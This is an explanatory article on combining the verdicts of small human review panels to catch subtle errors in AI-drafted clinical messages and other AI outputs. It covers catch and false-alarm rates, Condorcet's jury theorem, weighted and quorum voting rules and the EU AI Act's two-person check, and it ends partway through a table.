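# Pooling the judgments of small human panels to catch subtle AI failures

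## What does a review panel do, and what makes an AI failure subtle?

A review panel is a small group of people, usually two to seven, who judge the same AI output and whose judgments are combined into one decision. In medicine, a second doctor often reads a difficult scan, and the same practice is now applied to text written by language models.

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic that her calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight, and asks what to take for it. A language model drafts a reply for a doctor to send. The draft is courteous, recommends rest, a raised leg and an ordinary painkiller, and offers an appointment next week. It doesn't mention that a swollen calf after a flight can mean a blood clot, or that a doctor should examine her today. Three doctors review the draft independently. Two approve it and one objects. The clinic sends the bad advice if it follows the majority,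 but holds it back if one objection is enough.

The three doctors are the panel. The clinic could also check the draft with an automated monitor, a program (often itself a language model) that checks AI outputs without a person. Any checker, human or machine, has a catch rate, which is the share of faulty outputs it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs it flags. A doctor who objects to every draft has a perfect catch rate but doesn't help the clinic tell faulty drafts from sound ones. For this reason, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, call a detection figure without its false-alarm rate "uninterpretable".

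The base rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that are faulty. Ground truth is the answer used to score the reviewers. The example stipulates that the draft is faulty, but a real clinic has to get its ground truth another way, perhaps from a later diagnosis or a slower, more careful review. Researchers often use a planted error instead, which is a known fault they put into an output to see who catches it.

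### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, looks like the natural way to compare reviewers. It works badly when most outputs are sound. Take 1,000 outputs of which 10 are faulty, and three imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Faulty outputs flagged (of 10) | Sound outputs flagged (of 990) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |
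| Flags rarely | 3 | 10 | 30% | 1.0% | 98.3% |
| Flags readily | 8 | 50 | 80% | 5.1% | 94.8% |

Ranking the reviewers by accuracy exactly reverses their order by catch rate and puts the reviewer who does nothing first. The third reviewer has the highest catch rate but isn't necessarily the best. That reviewer catches five more faults than the second but raises 40 more false alarms, which means eight wasted checks for each extra catch. A clinic would presumably accept that many wasted checks to catch a missed blood clot, but not to catch a clumsy greeting.

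The same thing happens with real monitors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built at Stanford to check AI-drafted replies to patients for 59 types of error. A physician's labels on 100 messages served as ground truth. At the finest level of scoring, with one verdict for each message and type of error, the basic monitor was right 95.3% of the time but caught only 30 of 102 errors. By the same counts, a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 97.2% of the time. An improved version, which also read up to five similar past exchanges, caught 59 of the 102 errors, but its accuracy of 96.7% was still lower than that of a monitor that never flagged anything.

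The physician found at least one error in 57 of the 100 messages. The error rate across all the clinic's messages is probably lower, because the team drew half the sample from messages the monitor had flagged and half from messages it had passed.

### How often doctors miss errors in AI drafts

A subtle failure is a fault that competent reviewers often miss, in an AI output that looks acceptable on ordinary inspection. Because the definition depends on what reviewers miss, the only way to tell whether a failure is subtle is to show the output to competent people and count how many miss the fault.

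Biro, Handley and colleagues studied physicians' reviews of AI-generated replies to patients in a 2025 paper, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to each review and edit 18 replies to common patient questions. Four of the replies contained significant errors. One misspelt the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach virus.

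At least 65% of the physicians missed each error. Only five of the 20 flagged the ketoacidosis case, and only one corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited each draft but left the error in. Editing is therefore not a reliable sign of careful review.

Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that seeing mostly sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, doctors could miss a larger share of errors in ordinary practice, since more than a fifth of the experiment's drafts were faulty and the rate in a clinic may well be lower.

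The physicians worked alone, but the ketoacidosis result can be used to estimate how panels would have done. Twenty people can form 1,140 different panels of three. At least one member had flagged the error in 685 of those panels (60%), so a panel that acts on a single objection would more often than not have stopped this draft. Two or more members had flagged it in only 160 (14%), so a panel that goes by majority would usually have sent it.

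That calculation covers only one error and 20 people. With so few people, a catch rate of five in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which become more common when a single objection is enough to flag a draft, and the reported figures cover only the four faulty drafts, not the 14 sound ones. At least one person could see each of these errors, but all 1,140 panels would have missed an error that none of the 20 could see (a shared blind spot).

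### What makes them hard to see

One explanation is that many of these faults are omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is missing. This is plausible, but the planted errors give it little support. Fox and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Most physicians also missed the misspelt drug name, which was in plain view. With only four planted errors, though, the experiment can't settle the question.

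The evidence that omissions are harder to detect is much stronger for automated monitors. Fox and colleagues had eight versions of a language-model monitor judge two copies of each clinical note, one sound and one with a single fault. The monitors gave the faulty copy the worse score 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something had been omitted, where chance would give 50%. A failure can therefore be almost undetectable to a monitor but no harder than usual for a person to catch.

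A second explanation is that reviewers remove the obvious faults and let the rest through. Chen and colleagues compared 132 drafts that clinicians had used with 1,438 that they had discarded. The used drafts had fewer errors, 0.27 per draft against 0.69. Incomplete answers, wrong names and other patients' data were rarer in the used drafts, while missed escalations of care, departures from clinical guidelines and missing safety-net instructions (what to watch for, and when to seek help) were slightly more common. We would expect this pattern if clinicians screen for surface flaws, but the increases were about one percentage point or less. The used drafts contained 36 errors in total, so one or two drafts could account for the increases. The counts also come from the improved monitor, which missed 43 of 102 errors when the team checked it against a physician.

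The AI's own suggestion may also make a failure harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside category ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than a usable product's would be, so the size of the drop may differ in practice. Still, a fault that is easy to see without a suggestion can be hard to see next to a confident answer, and every panel member who sees that answer is exposed to the same influence.

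### Three uses of a panel

The doctors in the opening example must decide quickly whether to release one draft to a patient. A fault they miss does harm directly, while a false alarm only adds a few minutes of rewriting. Reviewing every output this way is difficult because there are so many. Stanford's patient portal produced 246,588 message threads in about three months, according to Chen and colleagues, so assigning three readers to each would have required about 740,000 readings. Panels of this kind make sense for outputs where a mistake would be very harmful, or for a small number that another method has already selected.

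Panels also label data used to train or test other systems. For *RadMatch* (2026), a method of scoring AI-written radiology reports, four radiologists marked up reports, some with planted errors. Two of them read each report, without knowing which errors the researchers had planted. They raised few false alarms, recording three errors in 32 readings of the 16 reports without planted errors. Planting an error doesn't guarantee that it matters clinically. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant.

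Another common arrangement brings in a third person only to break ties. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* lists a study of replies to teenage patients and their families in which two pediatricians reviewed the drafts and a third resolved their disagreements. This saves effort, but if the first two both miss a fault, they don't disagree about it and so never bring it to the third.

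Mistakes in labels spread further than mistakes in a release decision. If the labelling physician overlooks a fault and a monitor catches it, the monitor loses marks for being right. Fox and colleagues came across a mild case. On 47 notes that they had repaired to serve as fault-free, one of their monitors raised a single false alarm, because a note left out the patient's age. A physician checked, and the age really was missing. (They went on counting it as a false alarm, since the monitor's rule concerned critical facts only and the physician did not grade the age as critical.)

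The remaining use is the audit, in which reviewers examine a sample to learn how a system performs overall. In a two-month pilot in 2024, which *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes, 31 physicians used an AI note-taker for 7,545 clinic notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%, for wrong inclusions, omissions, inventions and bias. An audit does nothing for the patients whose notes fall outside the sample. What it yields is an estimate of the base rate, and the raw count is a poor estimate if the reviewers miss things. The share of outputs they flag is

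flagged share = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate,

which one can solve for the base rate:

base rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose reviewers flag 5% of a sample, catching 30% of faulty outputs and raising false alarms on 2% of sound ones. The actual fault rate is then (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02), or about 11%, more than twice the rate they flagged. The measured rate also depends heavily on the checker. Fox and colleagues cite a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

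### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets a minimum number of reviewers in one place, Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, according to the European Commission's *Recital 17* page. One example is a system that matches faces in a crowd to stored photographs. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation using such a system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

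The reason, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73* page, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. Under the recital, the duty is light. The two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the separate checks automatically. The two-person requirement also has a large exception, since it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A good deal of remote identification probably takes place in these areas.

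The two-person rule does not bind anyone yet. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended that timetable, partly because the technical standards were late. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, now have until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has no entries between Article 11 and Article 17, so the wording of the two-person rule is unchanged.

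With exactly two checkers, Article 14(5) amounts to a panel in which one refusal blocks action. With three it is less clear, since two confirmations and one refusal would appear to satisfy "at least two". The larger gap is that Article 14(5) requires separate checks but doesn't require anyone to measure how often both checkers are wrong on the same match. A second opinion adds most when the two people's mistakes are unrelated, which is also the assumption behind Condorcet's theorem, the classical argument for majority voting. But the two checkers may well make the same mistake, because a search through a large database tends to turn up people who look alike, and both checkers then compare the same two misleading photographs.

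## How much do extra reviewers help if their errors are independent?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how much extra reviewers help when their errors are independent. His result is a benchmark for what a panel could achieve under favourable conditions. According to Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), researchers building on his work have studied how a group's accuracy depends on its members' competence, its decision rule and its size.

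### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a panel that chooses between two options, such as "faulty" and "sound", exactly one of which is correct. It assumes that every reviewer has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and that p is above one half. It also assumes that errors are independent, so one reviewer being wrong about an output doesn't change the probability that another is wrong about it. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the panel grows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains.

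For an odd number of reviewers n, the probability is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of reviewers who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%.

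If independent reviewers are each right more often than not, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Tossing a weighted coin works the same way. If it lands heads 70% of the time, one toss can easily come up tails, but tails will almost never win a majority of 1,000 tosses.

It is less obvious why a small increase should always help. Suppose one reviewer works alone and two more join. They change the verdict only if they both disagree with the first reviewer. With p at 0.7, the first reviewer is wrong and both newcomers are right in 0.3 × 0.49, or 14.7% of cases. The first reviewer is right and both newcomers are wrong in 0.7 × 0.09, or 6.3%. The newcomers therefore repair more verdicts than they spoil, and accuracy rises by the difference, 8.4 percentage points. The same reasoning works for a larger panel, where two newcomers matter only if the existing vote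 is one short of changing. In general, going from n reviewers to n + 2 changes the majority's accuracy by

C(n, (n + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2) × (2p − 1).

Only the last factor in this expression can be negative, and it is negative when p is below one half. When that happens, adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate.

### What three, five and seven reviewers achieve

| Accuracy of each reviewer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
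|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The first two extra reviewers help the most. When each reviewer is 70% accurate, going from one reviewer to three adds 8.4 percentage points to the panel's accuracy, from three to five adds 5.3, and from five to seven adds 3.7. The first two extra reviewers therefore provide nearly half the gain from adding six, and about three quarters of it when each reviewer is 90% accurate.

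Adding one reviewer to an odd-numbered panel does not make it more accurate if the panel decides by majority vote and breaks ties with a coin toss. For example, if each reviewer is right 70% of the time, panels of three and four are both right 78.4% of the time.

The table also shows that panels help least where individual reviewers are weakest, which is presumably where help is most needed. Nine independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time match a single reviewer who is right 90% of the time, but at 60% it takes about 40. Still, a group of less skilled people can beat a more skilled individual in practice. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that groups of nonspecialists outperformed individual specialists on cases matched to the specialist's field. The physicians listed possible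 diagnoses rather than giving yes-or-no verdicts, so Condorcet's formula doesn't apply directly.

The 40% row matters for subtle failures. A quarter of the physicians in the patient-message experiment flagged the ketoacidosis draft. If we treat 25% as each physician's chance of flagging it, a majority of three would flag it 15.6% of the time, a majority of five 10.4% and a majority of seven 7.1%. A clinic that added reviewers but still decided by majority would catch this failure less often. The physicians might still be right about most drafts, since a reviewer's accuracy on faulty outputs can differ greatly from her accuracy on sound ones.

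### When reviewers differ in skill

Assuming that all reviewers are equally skilled can be misleading. If one member of a panel is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the panel would do better to let its best member decide alone. The two weaker members overturn a right answer from her in 14.4% of cases (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) and a wrong one in only 3.6% (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6).

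Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, point out that enlarging a group can make its majority less accurate, even when every member is better than a coin toss. If members are added from most to least competent, and competence falls towards one half quickly enough, the majority's accuracy can fall towards one half too. If members are instead drawn at random from a fixed pool of people who are all better than chance, larger groups are more accurate on average.

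A panel that knows how accurate its members are can do better by giving the more accurate ones more weight. Suppose that half of all outputs are faulty, and that one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, on faulty and sound outputs alike. If the 90% reviewer flags an output, the odds that it is faulty are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Each approval from a 60% reviewer divides the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The panel can multiply these factors because the reviewers' errors are independent. If the 90% reviewer flags the output and both 60% reviewers approve it, the odds that it is faulty are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, even though two of the three reviewers approved it.

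Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each reviewer's vote should have the weight

log(p / (1 − p)).

A reviewer's optimal weight is the log odds of her being right. Nitzan and Paroush derived this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), as did Shapley and Grofman in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). With natural logarithms, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Five of the weaker reviewers can't outvote the stronger one, but six can if they all agree. A reviewer who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because her verdict is evidence for the opposite conclusion. If faults are rare, or if missing one is worse than a false alarm,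 the weights stay the same but the total needed to flag an output changes.

For three reviewers, simple majority is the best rule whenever the two weaker members' weights add up to more than the strongest member's. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* covers the general version of this question. How much more accurate the strongest member can be before the majority stops beating her depends on how accurate the other two are. She must be below about 69% if they are each right 60% of the time, but can be as good as 94% if they are each right 80% of the time.

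Weaker reviewers add little to a strong one, even when their votes are weighted optimally. Take a panel of five whose members are right 90%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 84.4% of the time. The optimal rule, which follows the best member unless all four others disagree with her, is right 90.5% of the time, so the four extra people add only half a percentage point to the best member's own accuracy.

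All of this assumes that someone knows how skilled each reviewer is. *Making better decisions in groups* recommends taking individual reliability into account but also raises the question of how to assess it. A short test gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who gets 14 of 20 test cases right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so her proper weight could be anything from slightly below zero to nearly 1.8. A clinic could easily give the most weight to a reviewer who was just lucky on the test.

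### Evidence from cancer diagnosis

In the 2016 paper *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues examined when pooled judgments beat those of a group's best member. They used existing data in which, according to the news report *Are Five Docs Better than One for Diagnosis?* (2016), 101 radiologists had made 16,813 assessments of 182 mammograms and 40 dermatologists had made 4,320 assessments of 108 skin lesions. In each assessment, the doctor had decided whether the patient had cancer and stated a level of confidence. The researchers knew the actual diagnoses, so they could score every doctor.

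The researchers simulated groups by combining judgments that the doctors had already made on their own. They took the majority's diagnosis in groups of three and five, and separately tried taking the most confident doctor's diagnosis in groups of two, three and five.

Under both rules, the group tended to beat its best member when members were about equally accurate, and did worse than its best member when their accuracy differed too much. *Diagnoses*, a summary from the lead author's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, adds that this held across group sizes and across accuracy levels of the best member. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern in readings of spine X-rays.

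The institute's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which the independent-error model can roughly estimate. Three members who are each 80% accurate would beat any one of them by 9.6 points, whereas the panel of 90%, 60% and 60% falls 10.8 points short of its best member. Real groups probably gain less than the model predicts, because "independent" in these studies means that the doctors judged separately, and they can still find the same images hard.

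An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015), found that pooling radiologists' assessments caught more cancers than single radiologists did. According to its subtitle, the collective outperforms the best radiologist, but the 2016 result suggests that this is true only of some groups. Wolf's institute, IGB, reports that the benefit appears with three or four assessments and starts to level off at about eight or ten. The levelling off doesn't prove that the radiologists made the same errors, because Condorcet's formula produces diminishing returns even when errors are completely independent.

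Beating the best member is also a demanding standard, and it isn't always the relevant one, because a clinic usually has to choose its reviewer before it knows who is best. In the panel of 90%, 60% and 60%, a member picked at random is right 70% of the time, so the majority's 79.2% is a clear improvement. The spine-imaging researchers recommend pooling judgments when there is no prior information about individual skill.

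Kurvers and colleagues go further and recommend similarity in accuracy as a key criterion for assembling groups, but sorting reviewers by skill does not necessarily reduce mistakes overall. Suppose three reviewers are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Grouping them by skill would give panels that are right 97.2% and 64.8% of the time, an average of 81.0%. Each panel would beat its best member, but mixing the reviewers would produce fewer mistakes overall. A panel with two strong reviewers would be right 91.8% of the time and a panel with one would be right 79.2% of the time, an average of 85.5%. If the panel with one strong reviewer deferred to that reviewer, the average would rise to 90.9%.

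### Why independence and competence conflict

Putting reviewers in separate rooms stops them from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The three doctors who review the reply about the swollen calf all read the same patient message and the same reassuring draft, and they probably learned medicine from similar books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, ways of thinking and surroundings, such as noise or heat, as causes that can affect several people's votes at once. If one doctor gets the case wrong, the case is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to get it wrong too.

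Theorists usually restore independence by holding the common causes of error fixed. Among cases with the same evidence, equally misleading and read under the same conditions, one doctor's error no longer reveals anything about how misleading the case is, so the remaining errors are plausibly independent. But Condorcet's argument then requires each doctor to be right more than half the time on every such set of cases, including the misleading ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in security footage. Jurors will usually be wrong about this defendant, even if they are right about most others.

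Independence is plausible within one kind of case, while competence is plausible when we average over many kinds. The two assumptions are logically compatible, but real problems rarely satisfy both in the sense the theorem needs.

Adding reviewers can make a panel less accurate even if their errors are independent on each output and each reviewer is right more often than not overall. Suppose reviewers are always right on 40% of outputs, and right only 40% of the time on the rest. Each reviewer is then right 64% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right 61.1% of the time and a majority of seven 57.4%. A very large panel would be right only on the easy 40%.

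Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's competence assumption with a weaker one, "tendency to competence". Reviewers can do worse than chance on some cases, as long as cases with any given accuracy above 50% are at least as common as cases equally far below 50%. For example, cases that reviewers judge with 70% accuracy must be at least as common as those they judge with 30% accuracy. If this holds and reviewers' errors are independent of one another within each case, larger panels are still more accurate, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty. It approaches the share of cases on which reviewers do better than chance, plus half the share on which they do exactly as well as chance.

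Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time on five sixths of outputs and 20% of the time on the remaining sixth. Each is then right 70% of the time overall, as in Condorcet's version.

| | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every output | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 100% |
| 80% on most outputs, 20% on the rest | 76.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 83.3% |

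Adding reviewers makes the panel more reliable overall but less reliable on the misleading sixth of cases. On those, a single reviewer is right 20% of the time, a majority of three 10.4% and a majority of seven 3.3%.

A person who discovers that she is usually wrong can do better than chance by reversing all her verdicts, which Dietrich and Spiekermann offer as an argument against systematic incompetence. This doesn't help a reviewer who is wrong only about misleading outputs, because she would have to know which outputs were misleading to know which verdicts to reverse.

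For subtle failures, even the weaker assumption, tendency to competence, is doubtful. The physicians in the patient-message experiment did worse than chance on every faulty draft. The assumption might still hold across all drafts, since most are sound, but it didn't hold across the faulty ones, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a larger majority to catch more of them.

Independence is more plausible if each reviewer brings new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers doctors who each run their own test on a patient, so that a larger group adds information and not just more interpretations of the same information. A clinic could do something similar by having one doctor check the draft against the patient's record while another calls the patient. Some dependence would remain. Something about the patient's body could make every test unreliable, and a symptom the patient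 never noticed would be missing from both the record and the call.

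## How many flags should it take to raise an alarm?

Under Condorcet's formula, approving a sound output counts as much as stopping a faulty one. Majority voting can therefore look good even when, as with the ketoacidosis draft, a majority is less likely to catch the fault than one reviewer working alone.

A panel that follows a quorum rule raises an alarm once a set number of its members flag the output. With three reviewers, that number can be one (the any-flag rule), two (a majority), or three (unanimity).

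### How often experts caught planted errors

We need realistic rates to compare the rules, and an experiment on AI-written ratings supplies some. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a language-model judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten of these qualities without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its rationale, rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They kept 26 of these planted errors for the analysis, all of which an expert could have identified from the video alone.

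If we count an agreement of 1 or 2 as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

At least half of these flags came without a changed rating. The experts revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, barely more than the 17% they revised where it was correct. Twelve experts rated 26 errors each, so of 312 ratings, about 137 came with a flag but only about 66 were revised. An expert whose own rating was already sound has no reason to change it when she sees a bad one, so a flag without a revision isn't necessarily a failure. But a panel that looked only for changed ratings would miss most of these flags, so it should ask its members directly whether the AI is wrong.

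The study is small, and a single researcher set the ground truth after reading the AI's comments. However, the experts' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores hardly changed when the ground truth was set in four other ways. At least one real error would have escaped any flagging rule. One video put DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation in the first round, although the AI judge flagged it.

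### Any flag, a majority or all three

Suppose three reviewers each catch 44% of faulty outputs and raise false alarms on 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, the panel misses a fault only when all three reviewers miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.56³, or 82%, of faults. Requiring two flags catches 3 × 0.44² × 0.56 + 0.44³, or 41%, and requiring all three catches 0.44³, or 8.5%. Replacing 0.44 with 0.10 and 0.56 with 0.90 in these formulas gives false-alarm rates of 27%, 2.8% and 0.1%.

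The table applies these rates to 10,000 outputs with a base rate of 1%, so that 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 44% | 10% | 44 | 990 | 4% |
| Any of three | 82% | 27% | 82 | 2,683 | 3% |
| Two of three | 41% | 2.8% | 41 | 277 | 13% |
| All three | 8.5% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 46% |

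A majority vote catches slightly fewer faults than one reviewer, but its accuracy is higher (96.6% compared with 89.5%) because it clears more of the sound outputs. As the panel grows, the majority vote's accuracy approaches 99%, while the share of faults it catches falls towards zero.

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues explain in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (2019) how a large panel can avoid this. The quorum, which is the share of members who must flag an output to raise an alarm, has to lie between the individual false-alarm and catch rates. With the rates above, about 44% of a very large panel would flag a faulty output and about 10% would flag a sound one. A quorum of a quarter would separate faulty outputs from sound ones almost perfectly, but a quorum of half would let both through.

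Small panels can't separate failures from sound outputs as cleanly as large ones, because the share of members who flag varies more by chance. With three reviewers, no quorum beats a single reviewer on both catch rate and false-alarm rate. Requiring one flag raises more false alarms, and requiring two or three catches fewer failures. Four reviewers do better than one on both rates if the panel requires two flags, catching 59% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Seven reviewers with a quorum of three catch 66% with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, which is better on both rates than three reviewers deciding by majority.

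### A closer look at flagged outputs

If every alarm blocked an output, the any-flag panel would hold back more than a quarter of all sound outputs. The usual answer is two-stage review, in which any flag triggers a closer look and only that second review can block the output. In the example, that means 2,765 closer looks for every 10,000 outputs. If the second review confirmed 90% of the flagged faults and cleared 90% of the flagged sound outputs, the two stages together would catch 74% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. That is nearly twice the catch rate of a majority of three, with about as many false alarms.

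The gain depends on the 90% figures, which are invented. If another reviewer who catches 44% of faults does the closer look, the process catches 36%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. The closer look needs something the first stage lacked, such as more time, the patient's full record or a specialist.

A third reader who only settles disagreements does not necessarily provide this. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes this arrangement at Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, where radiologists read mammograms. A mammogram counts as suspicious when two of the three radiologists would call it suspicious. If the third is no better than the first two, this is a majority vote that needs fewer readings. With the rates in the example, about 18% of outputs would need the third reader, and the catch rate would still be 41%.

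*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares the cost of a closer review, C, with the loss from releasing a faulty answer, L. If the review reliably finds the fault, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault is above C/L. When exactly one of the three reviewers in the example flags an output, that probability is 1.7%, so a closer review is worthwhile if it costs less than about 1/59 of the loss from releasing a faulty answer.

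### Deriving the rule from costs

The same reasoning gives the best rule for the panel's final decision. Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of A times the probability that the output is sound, and releasing the output has an expected cost of M times the probability that it is faulty. The panel should raise an alarm when the first is smaller, that is, when

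P(faulty | votes) / P(sound | votes) > A / M.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the odds before anyone voted, b/(1 − b) for a base rate b, multiplied by a likelihood ratio for each vote. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that vote is on a faulty output than on a sound one. For a reviewer with catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, it is c/f for a flag and (1 − c)/(1 − f) for an approval. Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the reviewers' errors are independent among faulty outputs and among sound ones. Taking logarithms, the panel should raise an alarm when

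sum of log-likelihood ratios > log((1 − b)/b) + log(A/M).

With the EduPanel rates and natural logarithms, a flag adds log(0.44/0.10), or 1.48, and an approval subtracts only 0.47, so one flag outweighs three approvals. An approval is weak evidence that an output is sound because these reviewers approve most faulty outputs as well as most sound ones. A majority vote, however, gives flags and approvals equal weight.

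Equal weights are correct for a reviewer who is equally accurate on faulty and sound outputs. The formula then reduces to the log odds that she is right, which is Nitzan and Paroush's weight. Marshall and colleagues credit Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) with the general solution, which allows for both kinds of error, unequal costs and reviewers of different ability. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a similar cost argument to defend a strict rule for checking scientific claims, under which one contradicted critical condition reverses a verdict of "supported".

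If all the reviewers have the same catch rate and the same false-alarm rate, only the number of flags matters, and the rule reduces to a quorum, a minimum number of flags. If their rates differ, it also matters who flagged. A flag from a reviewer who flags almost everything adds little evidence, while a flag from someone who rarely objects may be enough to raise the alarm.

For the three reviewers in the example, the best quorum depends on the base rate and on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm:

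| Best rule | Cost of a miss, in false alarms (base rate 1%) | Cost of a miss, in false alarms (base rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 58 to 411 | 2.3 to 17 |
| Two of three | 8.2 to 58 | 0.33 to 2.3 |
| All three | 1.2 to 8.2 | 0.05 to 0.33 |

At a base rate of 1%, if a miss is more than 411 times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should treat an output as suspect even when nobody flags it. If a miss is less than 1.2 times as bad, the panel should release the output even when all three members flag it. A missed blood clot plausibly belongs in the top row or above it, and a clumsy greeting in the bottom row or below it. A clinic that reviews for both kinds of fault would benefit from asking its doctors what they object to, because the same number of flags can justify an alarm for one kind and not for the other.

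### How pooling evens out strict and lenient reviewers

The calculation treats the three reviewers as interchangeable, but experts differ in how much evidence they want before they flag something. Whether an output raises an alarm can then depend on who reviews it. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues measured how much pooling reduces such differences in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (2021), using existing verdicts from 101 radiologists, 40 dermatologists and 36 fingerprint examiners. They repeatedly drew two experts at random and compared their catch rates, then did the same with pairs of panels that decided by majority.

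| Experts | Average gap in catch rate between two individuals | Average gap between two panels of five | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
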